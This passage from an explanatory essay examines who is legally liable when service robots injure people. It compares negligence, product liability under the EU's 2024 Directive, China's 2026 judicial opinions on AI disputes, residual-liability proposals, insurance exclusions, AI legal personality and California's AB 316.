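In both accounts the child and the robot touched, but the accounts differ on whether the robot was moving at that moment and whether it kept moving afterwards. An accurately timed record of the wheels' rotation could probably settle both points. The absence of a motor fault is weaker evidence, because it supports Knightscope's account only if driving over a toddler's foot strains the motor enough to register as a fault. An engineer could test this with a dummy foot, but would need access to the robot and its records. Knightscope held those records, so the public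 had only the company's description of them to compare with the mother's memory and her photographs of the injuries.

Teng also said a security guard had told her that a robot hit another child the same week, while Knightscope said this was the first reported injury in 25,000 miles of operation. Both statements could be true if nobody had told the company about the other child. In a claim against the shopping centre, the guard's knowledge could matter more than the video, because a centre that knew of one collision and kept the robot running would struggle to show it had taken reasonable care.

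### Five parties to a collision in a mall

Suppose a cleaning robot in a mall hits a four-year-old who steps out from behind a pillar on a Saturday morning. The mall had hired a cleaning contractor, which set the robot's speed and schedule. One company made the robot and another supplied its navigation software. The child's family could sue any of these four businesses, and each could argue that the family was partly at fault.

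The claim against the mall resembles the one in Chaozhou. The family must normally show that the mall controlled the area and that its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. The claim may fail if the mall chose a competent contractor, checked its work and had no warning of danger. It may also fail on causation. If the family complains that there was no warning sign, they have to argue that a sign would have made the parents hold the child's hand, because a four-year-old probably can't read one. A stronger argument is that the mall should have allowed the robot to run only after closing time, when no children were in the building.

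A mall can sometimes argue that someone else caused the accident. In June 2026, a robot dog injured a two-year-old girl outside a robot shop in Wuhan, and her family said that another child had been operating it. When a third party causes an injury, China's Civil Code makes that person liable, and a business that failed in its safety duty bears only supplementary liability. An unattended cleaning robot has no operator, so the mall can't make this argument unless someone pushed the robot or tampered with its settings.

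To win a negligence claim against the cleaning contractor, the robot's deployer, the family must show that a reasonable contractor would have chosen a lower speed, a different hour or a route further from the pillar, and that this would have prevented the injury. In the earlier stopping-distance example, causation was easy to prove because the robot would have stopped in time at a lower speed. Carelessness is harder to prove because the contractor can reply that it followed the manufacturer's instructions and kept within the standard's speed limit. The family may not know what speed the contractor had set. If an employee forgot to clean the robot's sensors, the contractor is also vicariously liable for that mistake.

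To win against the manufacturer, the family has to prove that a defect caused the injury. If one robot left the factory with a loose sensor, they can show the defect by comparing it with others of the same model. If every robot of that model would have hit the child, they have to show that the design was defective, usually by showing that a safer one was feasible. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) calls strict product liability a "zombie regime" because American claimants who allege a design defect still have to show something very like fault.

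An accident at a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016 shows how a manufacturer can blame the people using its machine. A member of the exhibitor's staff pressed "forward" instead of "back", the robot broke a glass panel, and the glass cut a visitor's ankle. The manufacturer said the accident had nothing to do with the robot's quality, and that the robot's face cover was open, which switched off the obstacle sensors. This supports the claim of operator error, but it also raises a question about the design, because the manufacturer could presumably have prevented the robot from driving with its sensors off.

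The navigation software supplier may be responsible for the decision that led to the collision, but it is the hardest of the four to sue. The family must show that the software caused the injury, rather than the laser scanner, the brakes or the map. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, told the *People's Daily* that when hardware and software together injure someone, it is difficult to determine what developers, operators and users are each responsible for. The family also has no contract with the supplier, and in some countries it is unclear whether software alone counts as a product. If it does not, the family has to prove that the programmers were negligent.

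Each defendant will probably argue that the parents should have watched their child. In Chaozhou this halved the compensation. In England a parent's carelessness does not reduce the child's own claim, so the defendant must compensate the child in full and can then ask the parent to contribute. A distracted adult who walked into the robot while reading a phone would lose part of the compensation in either country.

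Contracts among the four businesses can shift the cost again. The mall may have required the contractor to reimburse it for any claim, and the contractor may have a similar promise from the manufacturer. These agreements determine who finally bears the loss, but they don't prevent the family from suing the mall.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rewritten the rules for claims against manufacturers and software suppliers in a new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces one from 1985. It covers products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, even if the accident happens years later. Two identical robots in one mall may therefore come under different laws if the contractor bought them a year apart.

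Member states have until the same date to write the Directive into national law, and a claimant needs to check whether the relevant country has done so. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, a family there cannot sue a manufacturer under the Directive alone. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

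Liability remains strict, but the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can be expected to use it, how it interacts with other products, and how any ability to keep learning affects its safety. Only individuals can claim, so the mall could not use the Directive to recover the price of a display case. Individuals can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work.

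**Software.** The Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. The supplier of the mall robot's navigation software can therefore be strictly liable as the maker of a defective component. A digital service that a robot needs to work, such as remote mapping, also counts as a component. If the software supplier and the robot's manufacturer are both liable, the family can claim the whole sum from either, and the two companies must settle how to divide it. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a robot remains liable for the robot.

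**Defects that arise after the sale.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect results from something still within its control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update makes the mall robot ignore objects less than a metre tall, for example, the manufacturer is liable even though the robot was safe when sold to the contractor. If the manufacturer offers a correction that the contractor never installs, the failure to install it is outside the manufacturer's control, and the family's claim against the contractor becomes much stronger.

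**Disclosure of evidence.** A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. If these rules had covered the Stanford incident, Teng could have used her photographs and her own account to ask for the wheel records and the uncut video.

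A court must presume that a product was defective in three situations: the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered, the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. A cleaning robot that drives down an escalator has obviously malfunctioned, but one that brakes too late for a child behind a pillar may not have. IEC 63327 is a voluntary standard, so failing one of its tests would not automatically trigger the presumption, but it could help to show a breach of the EU's Machinery Regulation.

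If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the product was likely to be defective, or that a defect was likely to have caused the damage, and the court then presumes that point. The defendant can rebut these presumptions with evidence, so a robot manufacturer with good records may still win.

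The Directive seems more favorable than the Chaozhou court's approach to injured children with careless parents. It allows courts to reduce compensation because of the fault of the injured person or of someone the injured person is responsible for. A child is not responsible for a parent, so the parent's carelessness apparently counts as the act of a third party, which does not reduce the manufacturer's liability.

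The Directive does not cover negligence claims against the mall or the contractor. Their logs might contain the speed setting and the schedule, but to obtain them in a negligence case the family has to use ordinary national procedural rules, which vary considerably across the EU.

### China's 2026 opinions on AI disputes

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published 24 provisions, which it calls opinions, on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they are a judicial policy document rather than legislation or a formal judicial interpretation. They create no new law, but they guide courts in applying existing law and carry considerable authority in practice.

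Under the opinions, the claimant has to prove that the defendant was at fault unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. The official text, in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), lists factors for judges to consider, including the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system was, what its developers and providers did to prevent harm, and how far its user could foresee and control the harm. The cleaning contractor could therefore still be found at fault after handing decisions to a robot. If the contractor could choose the robot's hours, it had some control over who would be near the robot. According to Zhao, the court chose fault as the default because heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young.

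As an exception, Article 9 makes producers and sellers liable when a defect in an AI product causes harm. Sun Haoliang, a legal scholar writing in the *Legal Daily*'s *规则转译* (2026), places AI in physical form, such as self-driving cars, under product liability. Judges should decide whether such a product is defective by looking at its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. Generative AI, which mainly produces information, generally comes under the fault rule. On this division, a delivery robot clearly comes under product liability. Liability is less clear in China than under the EU Directive for a company that supplies only navigation software, because its code causes injury through somebody else's machine.

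The *People's Court Daily*'s *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports another provision, under which courts may find people who provide code modules free as open source not liable if they disclose what the modules do and their security risks. The provision is in the opinions' section on intellectual property, so it may not help a provider whose code contributed to a physical injury.

For vehicles, the opinions apply existing traffic and product liability law. According to commentary that members of the court published with the opinions, summarised in An Ranran's *读懂最高法新规* (2026), a court first divides responsibility among the parties to the accident, as it would with ordinary cars. It then looks at what caused the accident on each party's side. If a vehicle defect was the cause, the victim can claim from the producer or seller.

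If a defect in a car with driver assistance combines with a driver's mistake, the victim can sue the driver and the producer or seller together. Each pays a share that matches its responsibility, or an equal share if the court can't determine how responsible each one is. This helps victims whose driver has no money and too little insurance, but less than the commentary suggests. If the loss is 1 million yuan and the court holds the driver 60% responsible and the manufacturer 40%, a victim whose driver pays nothing still collects only 400,000 yuan. The opinions do not set out this division for fully autonomous cars. Zhang Li of the China University of Political Science and Law told An that such a car has no driver to share the liability, although people on board might one day have a duty to supervise it.

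Article 17 allows a party who cannot collect evidence for objective reasons to ask the court to obtain it, and the court can also act on its own initiative when necessary. Sun adds that a court can order the preservation of evidence. If a party that controls electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason, the court can presume that the other side's assertion is true. In vehicle cases, courts can also require producers, sellers or operators to hand over genuine and complete driving records, as far as the case requires. Someone injured by a mall robot would have to rely on the general rule in Article 17, since the vehicle provision covers road accidents.

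These powers address a gap in access to evidence. Zheng Fei, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the *People's Daily* that victims find it hard to prove causation and fault because companies hold the core technical data and operating logs. Ji Xuehong, who directs a research centre on the car industry, went further, telling Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, that the party with more information should carry more of the burden of proof. Carmakers could benefit too, because their data might show that a driver failed to take over in time.

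### Can the log speak for itself?

Casey thinks courts can handle robot accidents under ordinary negligence law because they can infer fault from recorded data, without the claimant having to find a faulty line of code. The argument extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the best-known case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. Barrels rarely fall out of windows unless someone has been careless, so the court expected the warehouse owner to explain the accident and didn't require the man to show who had dropped the barrel.

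In its traditional American form, the rule applies if the accident is of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, something under the defendant's exclusive control caused it, and the claimant did not contribute to it. In most states, a jury may then infer negligence but does not have to. Without recorded data, the collision in the mall would probably fail all three conditions. A robot can hit a child who suddenly steps out even if everyone has been careful. The contractor controlled the speed and the manufacturer controlled the brakes, so neither had exclusive control. The defendants will also argue that the child or the parents contributed.

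Recorded data can make the inference much stronger. The table shows four records investigators might find after the collision, each of which would lead the family to a different explanation.

| Finding in the log | Likely explanation | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detected the child 3 m ahead but did not slow down | A fault in the software or brakes | Which component failed, and whether a recent update caused it |
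| The sensors never registered the child, although the mall's cameras did | A failure of detection | Whether the cause was poor design or dirt that the contractor should have removed |
| The robot detected the child at 0.5 m and braked at once | The robot worked as designed | Whether its speed was reasonable beside that pillar |
| The wheels kept turning after the bumper touched the child | The safety stop failed | Whether anyone had ignored earlier faults |

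Casey's argument works best when the robot detected the child but did not slow down, or when its wheels kept turning after contact. A working robot should not do either, so the manufacturer has to explain the failure even if nobody can identify the faulty code. The argument is weaker when the robot braked at once, because the log shows exactly what happened but not whether 1.0 metre per second was a reasonable speed on a Saturday morning. To decide that, a court needs evidence about the mall, such as how many children visit and whether the contractor had seen near misses.

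Casey's main example has the same difficulty. In December 2017, a self-driving car belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began to change lanes in San Francisco at 12 miles per hour. When a minivan ahead slowed down, the car moved back towards its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the space. Nilsson injured his shoulder. Cruise's accident report described the manoeuvre in detail, but the police and Nilsson still disagreed about who should have given way. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking when it was not safe, while Nilsson sued General Motors, alleging that the car had driven negligently. More data about the car's movements would not necessarily have resolved the disagreement. The parties settled in 2018, so no court decided the question.

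A log can also mislead if it covers too short a period. Liu describes crashes in which a driver-assistance system switched itself off about a second before impact. If investigators looked only at the moment of collision, they would find the driver in control. They also need the preceding seconds, to see what the system had detected and whether the driver had a realistic chance to react. For a cleaning robot they may need weeks of records, because the important decision could be somebody's deletion of a no-go zone a month earlier.

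Access to data is a more basic problem for Casey's argument. At Stanford, the data reached the public through a spokesman for the company that made the robot, so the public had to rely on the company's account. The EU's disclosure rules and China's Article 17 would let a court examine such data directly, and they make it risky for a company to withhold it. But a company can disclose only what it has, and SZROBOT does not require robots to record sensor readings. A robot that keeps only the required records might leave nothing to show whether it had detected the child. The EU presumption for withheld evidence would not apply to readings that were never recorded, so the family would need to rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty. A manufacturer might conclude that it is safer to record less, but it would then have no data to rebut that presumption.

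Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring that robots keep certain records. Zheng has called for better retention of accident data. A Hangzhou regulation that took effect on 1 May 2026 encourages companies to give robots built on "embodied" AI individual codes and to record their production, sale, maintenance and disposal. These records could show that a mall's robot had missed an inspection, but not how far away the child was when the robot began to brake. That evidence may exist only in the robot's memory and on the mall's security cameras, so the family should ask both businesses to preserve it before newer recordings overwrite it.

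## Proposals for accidents that were nobody's fault

Suppose every defendant in the mall case wins because the court finds that the contractor's speed was reasonable for a Saturday morning and that the robot had no defect. The child is too young to be considered careless. The collision is then a residual accident, one that happens even though every party took reasonable care. Because there is no carelessness or defect to prove, the family bears the whole cost of the injury, even under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

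This outcome looks unfair because the family did not choose to have the robot there and gained little from it. Economists also object that only potential victims then have a financial reason to prevent the next such accident, and they cannot rewrite the robot's software.

### Manufacturer residual liability

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. Under this rule, a careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. The operator is whoever uses the robot, so in the mall it is the cleaning contractor.

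If the operator and the victim were both careless, lawmakers can make the operator pay for the whole loss, leave the whole loss with the victim, or have a court divide it according to how careless each was. In the model this choice does not affect anyone's behaviour, because each party does better by being careful under all three versions of the rule.

The rule applies to harm caused by a robot's decisions, such as a surgical robot cutting out healthy tissue it has classified as a tumour. It does not apply when a car's brakes fail, since the same crash could have happened with a human driver. Some bad decisions come from malfunctions, such as software bugs, and ordinary product liability can deal with many of those. Others come from what Guerra and colleagues call design limitations, when a robot meets a situation nobody foresaw and behaves badly. A scrubber that misjudges a mirrored Christmas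 display might be an example. The manufacturer may not have been careless or sold a defective machine, but more research could have prevented the accident.

The paper excludes "humans-out-of-the-loop" robots, by which it means robots that the operator cannot control at all. It counts maintenance, responding to warnings and keeping the robot out of hazardous places as control. A deployer of cleaning robots does all of these, so the rule would cover these robots even though nobody approves their individual decisions. If a deployer had no way to be careless with a robot, the rule would become strict liability for the manufacturer, with a defence if the victim was careless.

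### What the model assumes and concludes

In the model, the operator chooses a level of care, x, and how much to use the robot, w. The victim also chooses a level of care, y, and how much to do in places where the robot might cause harm, z. The manufacturer chooses how much to spend on research, r. An accident costs L, and p(x, y) is a probability that falls as either person takes more care. The best outcome for society is the one that maximises

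S = Vₒ(w) + Vᵥ(z) − (wz/r) · p(x, y) · L − wx − zy − r

Vₒ and Vᵥ are the benefits the operator and the victim get from their activities. The third term is the expected harm, which rises with both people's activity and falls with research. The remaining terms are the costs of prevention. People have to take care every time they do something, so the model multiplies the cost of care by the amount of activity. The manufacturer pays for research only once, however much the robot works.

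Research spending is at its best level when one more dollar would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar:

(wz/r²) · p · L = 1

Multiplying both sides by r shows that the manufacturer's research spending should then equal the expected harm that remains. This equality comes from the choice to divide expected harm by r, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for real robots. Guerra and colleagues report that their main conclusions also hold for more general formulas.

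Negligence law can enforce care by contractors and adult victims, because a court can find out whether the contractor cleaned the sensors or whether the victim was looking at a phone. It can't do the same for the manufacturer's research, because a judge would need to know what another year of research would have cost and achieved, and the manufacturer knows far more about this than any court. Courts also seldom ask whether a robot needed to run for so many hours.

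People who are liable only for negligence have no reason to take precautions that a court cannot check. Making them pay for accidents even when they have taken reasonable care gives them one, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. But only one party can bear the full cost of these accidents, so lawmakers have to decide whether they care most about the manufacturer's research, how much the operator uses the system, or the victim's activity. Guerra and colleagues give priority to the manufacturer's research.

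They conclude that under their rule operators and victims take enough care and the manufacturer does enough research. However, operators use their robots too much, and victims spend too much time around them, because neither expects to pay for accidents that happen despite their care. The result is therefore only what economists call "second-best".

### A $30 improvement

Suppose an accident costs $10,000 and a robot has a 0.5% chance of causing one each year after everyone has taken all the care a court can check. The expected harm is $50 a year. A further software improvement, costing $30 a year for each robot, would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected harm to $10, but no court could tell if the improvement was missing.

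| Yearly cost per robot | Without the improvement | With the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | $0 | $30 |
| Expected harm | $50 | $10 |
| Total cost to society | $50 | $40 |
| Manufacturer's cost under negligence | $0 | $30 |
| Manufacturer's cost under residual liability | $50 | $40 |

The improvement costs $30 and saves $40, so it is worth making. Under negligence, the manufacturer would pay the $30 but the victims would get the $40 saving, so the manufacturer has no financial reason to make it. Under residual liability, the manufacturer would get the saving instead, so the improvement would reduce its costs by $10.

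The rule also changes what customers pay. Under negligence, the safer robot costs $30 more, and careful contractors gain nothing by buying it because they are not liable for residual accidents anyway. Under residual liability, competing manufacturers have to include the expected compensation in their prices, so the safer robot is $10 cheaper and contractors will buy it even if they know nothing about its software.

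A manufacturer writes software only once, so whether an improvement is worth making depends on the size of its fleet. If the $30 is each robot's share of a $30,000 project for 1,000 robots, the manufacturer needs at least 750 robots in use to recover its money within a year. If the improvement lasts three years, 250 are enough. A smaller manufacturer would leave its robots as they are and pay for the accidents. Under the model, that is the right decision, though licensing the software from a larger firm, if possible, would be better still.

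Residual liability may also improve the evidence about an accident. The manufacturer pays unless it can show that someone else was careless, so it has a reason to fit robots with detailed logs. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to gather this evidence better than victims could. But a manufacturer that keeps the only log has a financial interest in blaming the contractor, so the contractor would need access to the same data.

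### Where the result weakens

A manufacturer can ignore losses that it will never be able to pay. If the firm in the example could pay only $2,000 before going bankrupt, its expected liability would be $10 without the improvement and $2 with it. It would not spend $30 to save $8. The improvement is worthwhile for the firm only if it can pay at least $7,500 of the $10,000. The rule therefore has the least influence on robot start-ups with little money.

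A robot can also remain in use after its manufacturer has gone out of business. Guerra and colleagues suggest treating the use of an obsolete robot as negligence in itself, or requiring regular inspections and withdrawing approval from dangerous machines. Manufacturers still in business could lease robots instead of selling them, which would let them replace old models. These measures would take unsafe robots out of use, but they would not compensate someone injured by a robot that had passed its inspection and whose manufacturer no longer exists.

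When the manufacturer bears the cost of harm, the contractor may also use the system too much. Suppose the figures in the example are for one cleaning run a night, and the contractor considers adding a second. With the improved software, the second run adds about $10 a year of expected harm. If it is worth only $6 to the contractor, it should not take place. But the contractor will add it anyway, because the contractor gains the $6 and the manufacturer bears the $10.

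Guerra and colleagues propose a usage fee. If the manufacturer charges $10 for the second run, the contractor will cancel it. Cleaning robots already record their distance and working time, so the fee is practical. However, a flat hourly fee would be the same at 2 a.m. as on a Saturday morning, when the mall is much busier, so the manufacturer would need to charge by the time of day or the number of people the robot met. If deployers' choices about when and where to run robots cause most of the risk, it may be better to make deployers bear the remaining loss.

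Guerra and colleagues accept that this depends on which party's choices matter most, an empirical question that cannot be settled with their model. They favour manufacturers partly because a manufacturer can pass its costs on to users through fees, while users cannot easily pass theirs back. Their model assumes competitive markets and treats everyone who builds the robot as one firm, so it cannot be used to work out what a separate supplier of navigation software should pay. They also acknowledge that no legal system had adopted the rule, so there is no practical evidence of how it works. The closest existing practice may be that of the few medical AI developers who accept liability voluntarily.

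### Strict liability for operators

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. An operator could be the business that uses a system or a company that continuously supplies its data and essential support. It would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful, and it could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. The Parliament wanted to make insurance compulsory for these operators and proposed capping compensation at €2 million for death or physical injury and €1 million for damage to property. Operators of other AI systems would not be liable if they could prove that they had not been at fault, so victims would bear the loss from accidents that were nobody's fault.

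The best argument for this rule is that the operator decides where and how much to use the system, profits from it, and is usually easy for the victim to find. Some Chinese companies that rent out humanoid robots already behave much as if the rule applied to them. In March 2026, a robot performing martial arts in a shopping centre in Linyi struck a boy who had climbed over the safety cordon. Staff had repeatedly told people to stay back, but the rental company still paid all the boy's medical and nutrition costs, one of its employees told the *Legal Daily*. He said rental companies usually accept full responsibility to avoid disputes and keep their customers.

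The main objection is that operators cannot improve the software. In the $30 example, a contractor that bears the expected harm would pay $30 for an improvement that saves it $40. But it can't tell whether a robot has the improvement, and a dishonest manufacturer could advertise it without making it. Even a contractor with 500 robots would expect only 2.5 accidents a year without the improvement and 0.5 with it, so it could take years to learn whether a manufacturer was telling the truth. By then the manufacturer would probably be selling different software.

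### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of adopting the Parliament's plan. The proposal kept fault as the basis of liability but made fault cases easier to prove. A court could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, the court could also, under certain conditions, have presumed that the fault caused the system's behavior. For example, a family that proved the cleaning contractor had neglected the robot's sensors might not have needed to prove that dirt caused the robot to fail to detect their child.

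The proposal's strength was that it covered negligence claims against deployers, which the Product Liability Directive leaves to national law. Opponents argued that it would add another layer of rules before anyone knew how the EU's AI Act and the new product rules would work. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Even if adopted, the proposal would not have helped after a residual accident, because a presumption about what a fault caused does not help a claimant who cannot show any fault.

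### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, similar to car insurance, along with a fund to compensate victims when no insurance applied. An injured person would then be paid even if the manufacturer was bankrupt or the deployer had no money. Insurance would also turn a rare, large loss into a regular cost that a small cleaning company could plan for.

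But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If the contractor was not negligent and owes the family nothing, its insurer owes them nothing either, so compulsory insurance alone would not help after a residual accident. Lawmakers also have to make someone strictly liable, as the Parliament proposed in 2020, or require the insurer or fund to pay whether or not anyone is liable.

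A fund that pays every victim may weaken manufacturers' incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose 100 manufacturers of equal size contribute the same amount for each robot. If one of them makes the $30 improvement, the fund saves $40 on each of that firm's robots, but the saving is shared among all 100, so the firm's contribution falls by only 40 cents per robot. The fund could charge more to manufacturers with worse records, but when accidents are this rare, a small firm's record contains little information.

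Shavell has suggested that those strictly liable for accidents involving automated vehicles pay damages to the state. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would then have no reason to sue. Under their own rule, the victim receives the damages and so has a reason to sue.

### What insurers cover now

Many businesses used to rely on insurance policies that did not mention AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, ordinary cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology policies could cover software errors. Insurers are now adding explicit terms about AI, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

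In January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies. Businesses usually rely on these policies when a visitor is injured. The exclusions apply to systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. They are optional, but Jones Day expects in *AEye on Coverage* (2026) that they could spread widely because insurers rely heavily on Verisk's forms.

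A scrubber that follows lanes on a map probably does not fit this definition, but a robot that uses a language model to understand spoken instructions might. The answer is less clear if a contractor asks a chatbot to draw up the cleaning schedule and an ordinary robot following it hits someone at a busy hour. The exclusion applies to loss "arising out of" generative AI, and an insurer could argue that this includes the injury. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, predicts disputes over coverage under the new exclusions.

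Another insurer, Berkley, has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use or development of AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) says the exclusion is for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. It would therefore affect a company accused of giving bad advice through a chatbot more than one whose robot knocked somebody over.

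Businesses can still find cover, and some insurers may offer it for AI risks that others exclude, at an extra premium, according to Carrier Management (2026). Customers may also be able to negotiate exclusions away when they renew. Jones Day notes that cyber or property policies may cover a business interrupted by the failure of an AI logistics system. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are revising their policies for software agents, whose mistakes do not always fit older definitions of a hack. In Britain, some insurers now expressly include AI in their main commercial policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions (Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

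China has insurance specifically for robots, but few businesses use it. The *Legal Daily* reports that in April 2026 the insurer PICC made the country's first payment under a policy for robots with embodied AI, paying 5,976.87 yuan (about US$840) after a rented robot fell over. Most of the rental companies the newspaper interviewed did not know how to buy such a policy.

Insurers also sell policies for injuries to other people. An employee of one insurer told the business news outlet Yicai in September 2026 that her company negotiates most of them individually because it has no settled standards, and that it works mainly with leading manufacturers. Luo Sikai, a lawyer, added that insurers have almost no past claims to calculate premiums from. Robots change quickly, and manufacturers may not want to share their data. The lack of data is a serious problem for compulsory insurance, because an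 insurer that cannot distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 0.1% risk will charge the same premium for both, and the manufacturer again has no reason to spend the $30.

### Legal personality for robots

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution also asked the Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Like a company, a robot with this status could own money and pay compensation from it. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

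Supporters argue that legal personality gives victims something to sue when no human or company is within reach. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which maritime law allows a claimant to sue directly because the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can seize and sell the ship to pay the claim. Similarly, it could seize a program's money or stop its software from running.

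The comparison works less well for a cleaning robot, which usually has an owner who is easy to find. A used floor scrubber also might not sell for enough to pay for one serious injury, whereas a ship may be worth millions. Making the robot a legal person also does not settle when compensation is due. If nobody can show that the robot did anything wrong, the family still needs a rule of strict liability to win.

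The main objection is that owners could use the robot's separate legal personality to protect themselves from liability. A draft Delaware bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), shows how. It would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal person that can be sued in its own name. An AI agent would manage the company and act on its behalf. Each AIC would have one owner, who would have to provide a minimum amount of cash set by the state. If the company had enough cash at the time of a harmful act, the owner would generally not be liable for that act. Exceptions include using the company for fraud or wilful violations of the law, and knowingly or carelessly letting it do business outside its stated purpose.

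Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and the company causes an injury costing $400,000. The victim could be left $300,000 short unless the company has other assets or insurance. The draft requires the owner to top up the company when its cash falls below the minimum, and creditors can enforce this duty. But the owner can also dissolve the company, so it is unclear how much more the victim would recover. An owner may still be liable for their own carelessness, so the liability shield matters most when the owner was careful.

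The draft would help claimants in some ways. The company must keep records of the agent's actions, and a court would presume that the agent knew any fact it could derive from its training and intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that if no American state provides a supervised structure, AI-run businesses will move offshore, where courts can't reach them. They add that the test would end after 30 months and that officials could suspend any company in it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run the programme and that Nay founded the firm helping to build it. Delaware's legislators will probably consider the bill in 2027.

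Four other states have instead banned legal personality for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and, since then, Tennessee. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on the subject by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, explain that the four laws change little now, because AI systems already lack legal personality, but stop judges from recognising it later. The laws do not address whether an AI system may run a company, so they might not prevent a plan like Delaware's.

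Alexander and Caviola think the bans are premature, because an advanced agent that needed money and computing power might obey the law to avoid losing them. They accept that legal personality could also reduce human accountability, and they do not recommend it for today's language models. The incentive argument has little relevance to a floor scrubber, which would not change its behavior to avoid losing money.

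### California's AB 316

A company can try to blame its software even without a new law. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterward. When Moffatt claimed the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

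California's legislature wanted to rule out the same argument. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) cites the Air Canada case but acknowledges that no defendant was known to have succeeded with such a defence, so the bill was a precaution. It passed the state Assembly by 70 votes to 1. The governor signed it in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, and it took effect in January 2026.

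Under the law, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the mall case, the manufacturer, the software supplier and the cleaning contractor could not deny responsibility on the grounds that the robot made its own decision.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, feared that courts might read the bill as banning all evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and can present evidence that another person or company was partly at fault.

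Courts may find it difficult to separate the banned argument from the permitted ones. A contractor cannot escape liability by arguing that the robot left its route by itself, but it can argue that the robot had never done so in two years and that no reasonable contractor would have expected it to. Both arguments depend on much the same evidence, but the second is about what the contractor could have known, which negligence law has always considered.

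AB 316 does not create a new ground of liability either. The family must still prove negligence or a defect, so the law leaves them no better off after a residual accident. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems fair.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a decision applying AB 316. In July 2026, in a Delaware case that did not involve the law, a judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation claim against Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot. She decided this first stage under ordinary defamation precedents but recognised that the case might eventually raise new questions about AI (Claims Journal, 2026).

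## Automated trades and tax letters: whose knowledge and whose decision

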